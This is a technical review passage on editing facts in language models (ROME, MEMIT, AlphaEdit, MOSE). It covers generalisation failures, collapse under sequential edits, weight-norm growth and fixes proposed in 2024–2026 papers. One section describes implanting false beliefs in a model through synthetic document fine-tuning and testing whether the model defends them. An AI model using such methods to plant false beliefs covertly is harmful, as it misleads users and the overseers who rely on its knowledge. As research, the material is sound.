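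ROME's scores on CounterFact's paraphrased prompts depend heavily on whether the test compares two probabilities or checks the model's output. Even with teacher forcing and truncation, ROME's output on Llama-3-8b matched only 42.2 per cent of the target tokens after a rephrased prompt. Yoon and colleagues compared the probabilities of the new and old objects instead, and reported a paraphrase score of 98.1 for ROME on the same model. They may have edited a different layer, but a gap this large suggests that the new object is often more probable than the old one without being the model's answer.

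The evidence conflicts for larger batches. Yang and colleagues found that MEMIT did best on QAEdit when it made all its edits in one batch, yet no method they tried in batches reached 30 per cent on 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues later reported that Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the new object for 94.3 per cent of 2,000 CounterFact edits after one MEMIT batch. The two studies differ in their questions, model version and scoring, and neither shows which of these explains the conflicting results.

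### Edits in one direction, and their consequences

An edit also fails to change the same fact stated in reverse. ROME and MEMIT attach the new information to the subject's key, and a prompt that starts with the object never produces that key. If an edit gives Apple's Tim Cook a different job, the model can still complete "The CEO of Apple is" with his name. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limit for both methods. Most of CounterFact doesn't test for this failure, because the edit prompt and its paraphrases are about the subject.

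Reversal is one of many consequences that a changed fact should have. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits, each with questions about related facts that should change or stay the same. Some edits insert recent facts from the database Wikidata, and others replace true facts with false ones. The table shows the six kinds of question for an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column follows from how ROME and MEMIT work and isn't one of the study's findings.

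| Kind of question | What should hold after the edit | Difficulty for ROME and MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince | The edit writes nothing at Carminowe's key |
| Composition with the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | The model must first recall the new sibling, then a fact about him |
| Composition with another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | The prompt never names Prince |
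| Alias | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | The name ends in a different token, so its key differs |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | The search may push the new name to 95 per cent, leaving little for other siblings |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same | Every fact about Prince shares nearly the same key |

Cohen and colleagues tried three popular editing methods on five language models. The edits usually worked, but the models did poorly on most of the six kinds of question. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, with no change to the weights, gave the best results, though these also left much room for improvement.

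Writing the fact in the prompt has an advantage over editing the weights, because the model can attend to the fact while it answers and apply what it already knows about siblings. A weight edit helps only if the computation passes through the edited key.

CounterFact's edits make this worse, because many are false and have no settled consequences. For example, if an edit puts the Space Needle in Paris, it is unclear whether the model should also move the 1962 World's Fair there. RippleEdits avoids the problem by testing only facts within two steps of the edit. Researchers were still working on these failures in 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared.

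### How deeply the model adopts the fact

The most demanding tests check whether a model uses an implanted fact in practical work and defends it when challenged. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) compared three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct: a persuasive system prompt, synthetic document fine-tuning, and AlphaEdit, an editing method derived from MEMIT. It did not test ROME or MEMIT. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on about 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts written as if the false fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

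One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Slocum and colleagues asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate its maintenance budget. They also told the models that their training had included something false, and had another language model argue against the false fact for four turns.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect or consequence of the fact without the rest. Prompted models used the fact in their work but tended to stop asserting it under pressure. The models trained on documents mostly used it and kept asserting it under pressure, except when it contradicted basic knowledge, as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law does.

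The comparison doesn't suit AlphaEdit. Slocum and colleagues had to break several paragraphs of background on each fact into short statements with a subject and an object. Statements short enough for the method often lost their connection to one another, while longer ones filled the key with information about the surrounding words. Many statements also shared a subject, so their keys would be nearly identical and hard to separate. Adding more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently improve the results.

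A model might therefore reason better with a simple edit to the Space Needle's location than these results suggest. But AlphaEdit uses MEMIT's search for a target vector, and nothing in ROME or MEMIT would obviously make their edits easier for a model to reason with.

Another experiment in the study suggests a possible cause. The researchers kept the number of training documents at 40,000 but replaced the varied texts with paraphrases of a single description. The models still answered direct questions about the fact almost as well, but they applied it much less in indirect reasoning. ROME and MEMIT use an even narrower range of text, searching for a target vector with one sentence and some random prefixes. Their edits may be shallow partly because the search uses no prompts about the fact's consequences, and not only because they change so few weights.

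Training on documents takes about 20 million tokens of generated text per fact, which cost Slocum and colleagues roughly $80 with the model they mostly used, whereas a ROME edit takes a few seconds of computation. Like editing, it can also produce loud facts. Before the researchers added the web pages and put a special marker in front of each synthetic document, the trained models sometimes brought up the false fact when answering questions only distantly related to it.

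## What happens when edits accumulate

Keeping a model's facts up to date means editing it repeatedly over months or years. Under the original ROME and MEMIT update rules, repeated edits slowly erase earlier ones and eventually ruin the model. Researchers have since traced one kind of collapse to an error in ROME's code, and found that much of the remaining damage occurs because the update formula leaves out some information. Two methods from 2026 kept models usable after thousands of successive updates.

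### Why a sequence differs from a batch

MEMIT edits a batch of facts by solving one least-squares problem that balances all the new facts against one another and against the original outputs. When facts are edited in sequence, the editing program solves a new problem for each fact, starting from the matrix the previous edit produced.

The covariance term C still comes from the original model. It contains nothing about the subjects edited since then, so it doesn't specifically constrain the next update to preserve the Space Needle's new location.

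The two-dimensional example used earlier for ROME's formula shows what can happen. The first edit raised the output for the key (1, 1) from 1 to 2 in the first position. It also raised the output for the similar key (1, 0.9) from 1 to 1.92. Suppose a second ROME edit puts that output back to 1. Its residual is −0.92, and the formula for side effects gives the change at the first key:

−0.92 × 1.15 / 1.06 = −1.00

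The first fact's output falls from 2 back to 1, so the second edit has erased the first. A batch update would instead have been a compromise between the two facts.

Making edits in sequence also hides the total damage, because each edit is solved as a separate problem that includes only the error from that edit. If 100 edits each shift an ordinary output by a distance d in the same direction, the output ends up 100d from where it started, a squared error of 10,000d². The errors in the 100 separate problems are d² each and add up to only 100d².

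In ROME, C still describes ordinary keys accurately after many edits, because the weights below the edited layer do not change. MEMIT edits several layers, so a change to layer 3 alters the keys at layers 4 to 8, and C gradually becomes out of date at those layers.

### Gradual forgetting and sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made long sequences of single edits to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. They drew four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts and never edited the same subject twice within a set, so no edit was meant to overwrite an earlier one.

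With ROME, almost every new edit worked at first, but the neighbourhood score kept falling and the model slowly lost earlier edits. Then, between about 100 and 1,000 edits, the model lost many earlier edits at once, and from then on new edits also began to fail. The researchers call these two phases gradual and catastrophic forgetting. ROME still forgot more slowly than constrained fine-tuning, which kept only a handful of earlier edits at any time, and MEND, which lost nearly all of them immediately.

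The researchers also tested general ability on four language tasks: judging sentiment, recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. With ROME, scores declined gradually, then dropped sharply at the same point as the model's recall of earlier edits. Each task had only 200 examples, so a change of three or four points could be chance, but the final drop was far larger.

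A single edit can cause the collapse. When Gupta and colleagues inserted the fact that had triggered it into an unedited model, that model collapsed too. They call such edits "disabling edits". On average, a disabling edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one.

No single MEMIT edit caused a collapse on its own. The researchers used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time, and collapse began after about 1,400. Before that, MEMIT forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME, although more of its new edits failed. GPT-J also kept its general abilities for longer, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases well before the collapse. The edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse was harmless when made first, so the earlier edits must have contributed.

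### The key mismatch in ROME's code

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced disabling edits to the released code's mix of two keys. Write k* for the prefix-averaged key and k_b for the bare key, from the prompt without a prefix. The intended weight change is

Δ = (v* − W₀k*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

but the code computes

Δ = (v* − W₀k_b)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k_b)

The first denominator is a weighted squared length, so it is always positive. The second combines two different vectors and can get arbitrarily close to zero.

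In the two-dimensional example, C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1). Suppose the bare key is (1, −0.24) and the edit should raise its output by 1 in the first position. The denominator is then 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01, and the change to the matrix is [[25, 100], [0, 0]]. The bare key's output rises by 25 − 24 = 1, as requested. But the outputs for the two ordinary keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), shift by 25 and 100, compared with 0.2 and 0.8 under the intended formula. A disabling edit can therefore pass the efficacy test on its own prompt while severely distorting the model's other outputs.

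In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same flaw. They measured its effect using facts known to cause collapse, and tracked perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The last two columns give the worst result among those facts.

| Model | Average denominator, normal facts | Average denominator, collapse facts | Perplexity before editing | After, released code | After, averaged key throughout |
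|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

On GPT-2 XL, the numerator was only about twice its normal size, so the tiny denominator accounts for nearly all of the excess.

In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all the facts whose edits cause collapse have a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its key is quite different from the keys of later tokens. Adding a random prefix moves the subject away from the start, so the key averaged over prefixes is very different from the key without one. "The Space Needle is in" avoids the problem because the subject's name doesn't come first.

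Llama-2, Llama 3 and Mistral add a special token before every text, which protects single-token subjects in the same way. When Yang and colleagues removed it, these models collapsed too. Even with the token, Llama-2 collapses when edited with any of 21 facts from the 21,919 in CounterFact. The subjects of these facts end in a full stop, and the researchers don't explain these cases.

MEMIT's formula could explain why it resists disabling edits. For a single fact, MEMIT divides by 1 + q, and q can't be negative, so the denominator never falls below 1. This is simpler than the explanation Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli had suggested, that MEMIT spreads each fact over several layers.

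### What the corrected version fixes

*Rebuilding ROME* tests two repairs: r-ROME, which uses the averaged key everywhere, as originally intended, and p-ROME, which uses the bare key everywhere. The table gives results on GPT-J for the same 5,000 CounterFact facts, first as separate edits, each to a fresh model, and then as one sequence.

| Version | Overall, separate edits | Efficacy, sequence | Paraphrase, sequence | Neighbourhood, sequence | Overall, sequence |
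|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 89.3 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| r-ROME | 92.2 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| p-ROME | 91.4 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

Either repair prevents the sudden collapse, so using one key consistently matters more than which key is used. The flaw may also have contributed to ROME's score of 50.3 after 10,000 edits in the MEMIT paper, which came out before the correction.

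Editing in sequence still does serious damage. With r-ROME, the neighbourhood score was 80.6 after separate edits but 59.5 after the sequence, not far above guessing. On the neighbourhood prompts, the true object's average lead over the false one shrank from 26 percentage points to 0.16. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that general ability still declines over long sequences and that the updates keep growing, which they regard as an inherent limit of ROME.

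The correction also makes it hard to insert the facts that previously caused collapse. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, efficacy for these facts was only 5 per cent on GPT-2 XL and 31 per cent on GPT-J, because the test prompt still produces the unusual first-token key. The edits work only when the name comes later in the text. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised efficacy to 100 per cent on both models, but the edits carried over to only 17 and 33 per cent of paraphrases.

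### Growing weights

The edited matrices keep growing in norm even without disabling edits. In the study that introduced early stopping, Gupta and colleagues tracked the matrices' Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Over 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the norm grew to more than ten times its original value with MEMIT and to about twice its original value with AlphaEdit. The norms of the matrices in the other layers did not change.

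The researchers call this "importance hacking". A larger matrix adds longer vectors to the residual stream, so the edited layers have more influence on the prediction than the layers around them. This helps the new facts override old ones, but it also outweighs information from other layers that the model needs for general tasks.

Their remedy is to add a norm constraint to the least-squares objective. The problem stays quadratic, so it still has a closed-form solution. A penalty μ‖Δ‖² on the weight change, for example, would add μI to the matrix that MEMIT inverts. This increases the penalty on changes along directions that ordinary text rarely uses, which C alone penalises only slightly.

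ENCORE, the full method, combines the constraint with early stopping. The ENCORE paper reports 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B without loss of performance on general tasks. This result doesn't show how much the constraint achieves without early stopping. Each update also edited 100 facts at once, so the weights changed only 100 times.

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) attributes the growth to a feedback loop and addresses it by tying the length of each target vector to a fixed reference from the original model. MEMIT's search settings could well sustain such a loop, because they limit the change δ to a fraction of the hidden state's length. If earlier edits have lengthened the hidden state, the next δ can be longer too. The paper acknowledges that one fixed reference may not suit edits of very different difficulty.

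### Representation shattering

Norms measure how much a matrix has changed, but not how the change affects the model's knowledge. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied that effect in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using an artificial world in which they knew every fact.

Their world has 2,048 entities arranged in three different circular orders. In each order, eight relations link every entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these links, such as "entity 1, four steps clockwise, entity 5". When they plotted the model's internal representations of the entities, the points formed rings that matched the circular orders.

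They then used ROME to change single links. An edit that makes entity 3 the immediate neighbour of entity 1 contradicts what the model has learned about entity 2 and about every longer step through this part of the ring. To stay consistent, the model would have to revise all those links. Instead, the edits distorted the ring, sometimes beyond recognition, and the model got worse at recalling other facts and drawing inferences from them. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering.

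The distortion was greater when the edit moved an entity further round the circle. The researchers conclude that the harm depends on how strongly an edit conflicts with the structure the model has learned. But a more distant target may also need a larger residual, and damage to ordinary outputs grows with the square of its size. The distorted rings could therefore be partly a result of a larger weight change rather than a separate cause of damage.

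Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models when they edited facts about the days of the week, which those models also represent as a ring. They saw signs of the same effect in preliminary tests with countries and their cities, which form a tree. Most facts fit into a much looser structure than the order of the weekdays, so the synthetic results probably exaggerate the damage from a typical edit. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris contradicts some facts about Seattle, but it doesn't imply a new location for every other building.

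### Multiplying instead of adding

The methods so far all add a change to the old matrix. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, multiply it by an orthogonal matrix R instead:

Ŵ = RW₀, with RᵀR = I

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so the edited matrix keeps the same Frobenius norm and condition number however many edits follow. The condition number measures how unevenly a matrix stretches different inputs.

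To find R, the method, called MOSE, minimises MEMIT's two errors over orthogonal matrices only:

λ_C‖RW₀K₀ − W₀K₀‖² + ‖RW₀K_E − V_E‖²

This is the standard orthogonal Procrustes problem. The program puts the current outputs for old and new keys side by side in a matrix A, and the desired outputs in a matrix B, with the old keys weighted by √λ_C. It then computes the singular value decomposition BAᵀ = UΣVᵀ, and the best rotation is R = UVᵀ.

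A model can lose knowledge even if the norm stays constant. Xu and colleagues repeatedly multiplied a matrix by random orthogonal matrices to show that rotations leave its norm and condition number unchanged. Doing this to a layer would scramble all its outputs without changing either number. MOSE therefore has to rely on its first error term to protect old facts.

Rotation also limits what an edit can do. It keeps each output the same length, so it can reach a target vector exactly only if the target is as long as the current output. It also preserves the distance between any two outputs. If the matrix gives the Space Needle and another Seattle tower nearly the same output, a single rotation can't change the first tower's location to Paris and keep the second's as Seattle.

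In the published tests, these limits did little harm. The table gives scores after 4,000 CounterFact edits, made one at a time.

| Model | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, 8B | AlphaEdit | 90.2 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama 3, 8B | MOSE | 98.9 | 98.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | AlphaEdit | 95.2 | 92.4 | 84.2 |
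| Qwen2.5, 7B | MOSE | 99.8 | 99.0 | 91.0 |

MOSE scored lower on a dataset of edits to concepts, with a reliability of 78.6 on Llama 3, but beat AlphaEdit's 70.1. Xu and colleagues report that models kept 95.7 per cent of their original ability across four general tasks. Each MOSE edit took 18.6 seconds, compared with 16.2 for MEMIT.

Part of this lead comes from which layers MOSE edits, rather than from rotation. MOSE picks a layer for each fact, based on how strongly the layer responds to the prompt and how large a change it would need, and edits that layer and its two neighbours. In an ablation, editing a fixed layer gave the worst results, editing the chosen layer did better, and editing all three layers did best.

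### Making a sequence match a batch

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, kept addition but changed the update rule so that a sequence ends with the same weights as one batch. Suppose earlier edits have changed the matrix by Δ_old in total. For a new fact with key k, the rule is

Δ_new = Δ_old + (r − Δ_old k)kᵀA⁻¹

Here r = v − W₀k is the residual measured with the original matrix. The matrix A is MEMIT's C₀ plus kkᵀ for every fact so far, including the new one, so it protects earlier edits as well as ordinary text. The term Δ_old k is the amount by which earlier edits have already moved this key's output. By subtracting it, the program adds only the change that is still needed and corrects any unwanted drift at this key.

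Liu and colleagues compare this with two older kinds of rule. A history-agnostic rule, such as repeated MEMIT, uses only C₀ and the new key. A history-regularised rule, such as AlphaEdit's, includes earlier keys in A but doesn't subtract Δ_old k. A one-dimensional example in which C₀, every key and every residual equal 1 shows how much this matters.

| Rule | Change from each edit | Total after 10,000 edits | Proven limit on growth |
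|---|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | 1/2 | 5,000 | Linear |
| History-regularised | 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | 8.8 | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | Only what is still missing | 1.0 | Constant |

The proofs of these limits assume that keys and residuals never exceed a fixed size. As Liu and colleagues note, this assumption can fail near collapse, when the growing weights enlarge both. The logarithmic and constant limits also require the edited keys to cover every direction of the key space. That space has 14,336 dimensions in Llama 3 8B, so 10,000 edits can't cover it, and neither limit strictly applies to the experiments on that model.

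Liu and colleagues made 10,000 separate updates to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. As predicted, history-agnostic methods failed first, typically within a few hundred edits, while history-regularised ones lasted for thousands. With the history-regularised version of MEMIT, weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy on a sentiment task fell. Four techniques that trim each update after computing it delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

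The next table shows the results of editing Qwen3-8B with the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT on CounterFact. An edit counts as a success only if the new object is the model's top prediction.

| Edits | Success | Paraphrase | Locality | Sentiment task | General knowledge | Inference task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 83.0 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 70.5 | 80.5 |

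The locality scores are low, but an unedited model may not score much higher. On Llama 3, an editor called GRACE that stores its facts outside the weights scored 21.6, while AlphaEdit with the batch-equivalent rule scored 20.8. The paraphrase results are a more serious weakness, since half the edits fail when the wording changes. The norm at layer 4 also rose from 170 to 212 between 1,000 and 10,000 edits.

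Rounding errors matter over such long sequences. The fastest implementation updates both the inverse of A and the weights recursively, and its success rate after 10,000 edits was 81.2. Recomputing the whole change from the original weights each time gave 91.3, the same as making all the edits in one batch. Liu and colleagues report that their method takes 9 hours for 10,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 16 for MEMIT. That time is for the faster, less accurate version.

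It isn't always desirable for sequential edits to give the same result as a single batch. If the holder of an office changes twice, the sequence contains two target vectors for almost the same key, and least squares produces a compromise between them. The model's maintainer would have to remove the outdated key-target pair from the stored sums before adding the new one.

The two 2026 studies have conflicting results for AlphaEdit. Liu and colleagues found that it failed after about 2,000 edits to Llama 3, whereas Xu and colleagues measured 90 per cent reliability after 4,000. Neither study tested the other's method.

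### Layers, target vectors and update rules as causes

The update rule is responsible for the worst failures. Correcting the key in ROME's formula was enough to prevent edits that disable the model. Liu and colleagues edited the same layers with each of their three rules. Models failed within hundreds of edits under one rule and stayed usable after 10,000 under another, so a poor choice of layers can't explain the difference.

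*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) treats the loss of earlier edits and the collapse of the whole model as separate problems. It finds that the long-sequence methods it examines share a normalisation step. In theory, this step keeps the norm stable, which should help prevent collapse, and makes successive updates nearly perpendicular, which should reduce interference with earlier edits.

The target vector affects how quickly damage builds up. Early stopping, which changes only the target, delayed the loss of general ability but didn't prevent it. But searching for the target on an already edited model isn't necessarily harmful. Liu and colleagues tested this with MEMIT's usual division of each edit across layers and a rule that kept track of earlier edits. After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 93.8 with targets from the current model and 89.7 with targets from the original one.

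MOSE's ablation suggests that choosing layers for each fact improves results over long sequences of edits, although it doesn't show that a fixed choice causes collapse. When MEMIT edits several layers, changes to the lower layers make the stored sums for the higher ones outdated, so editing facts in sequence no longer exactly matches editing them in one batch.
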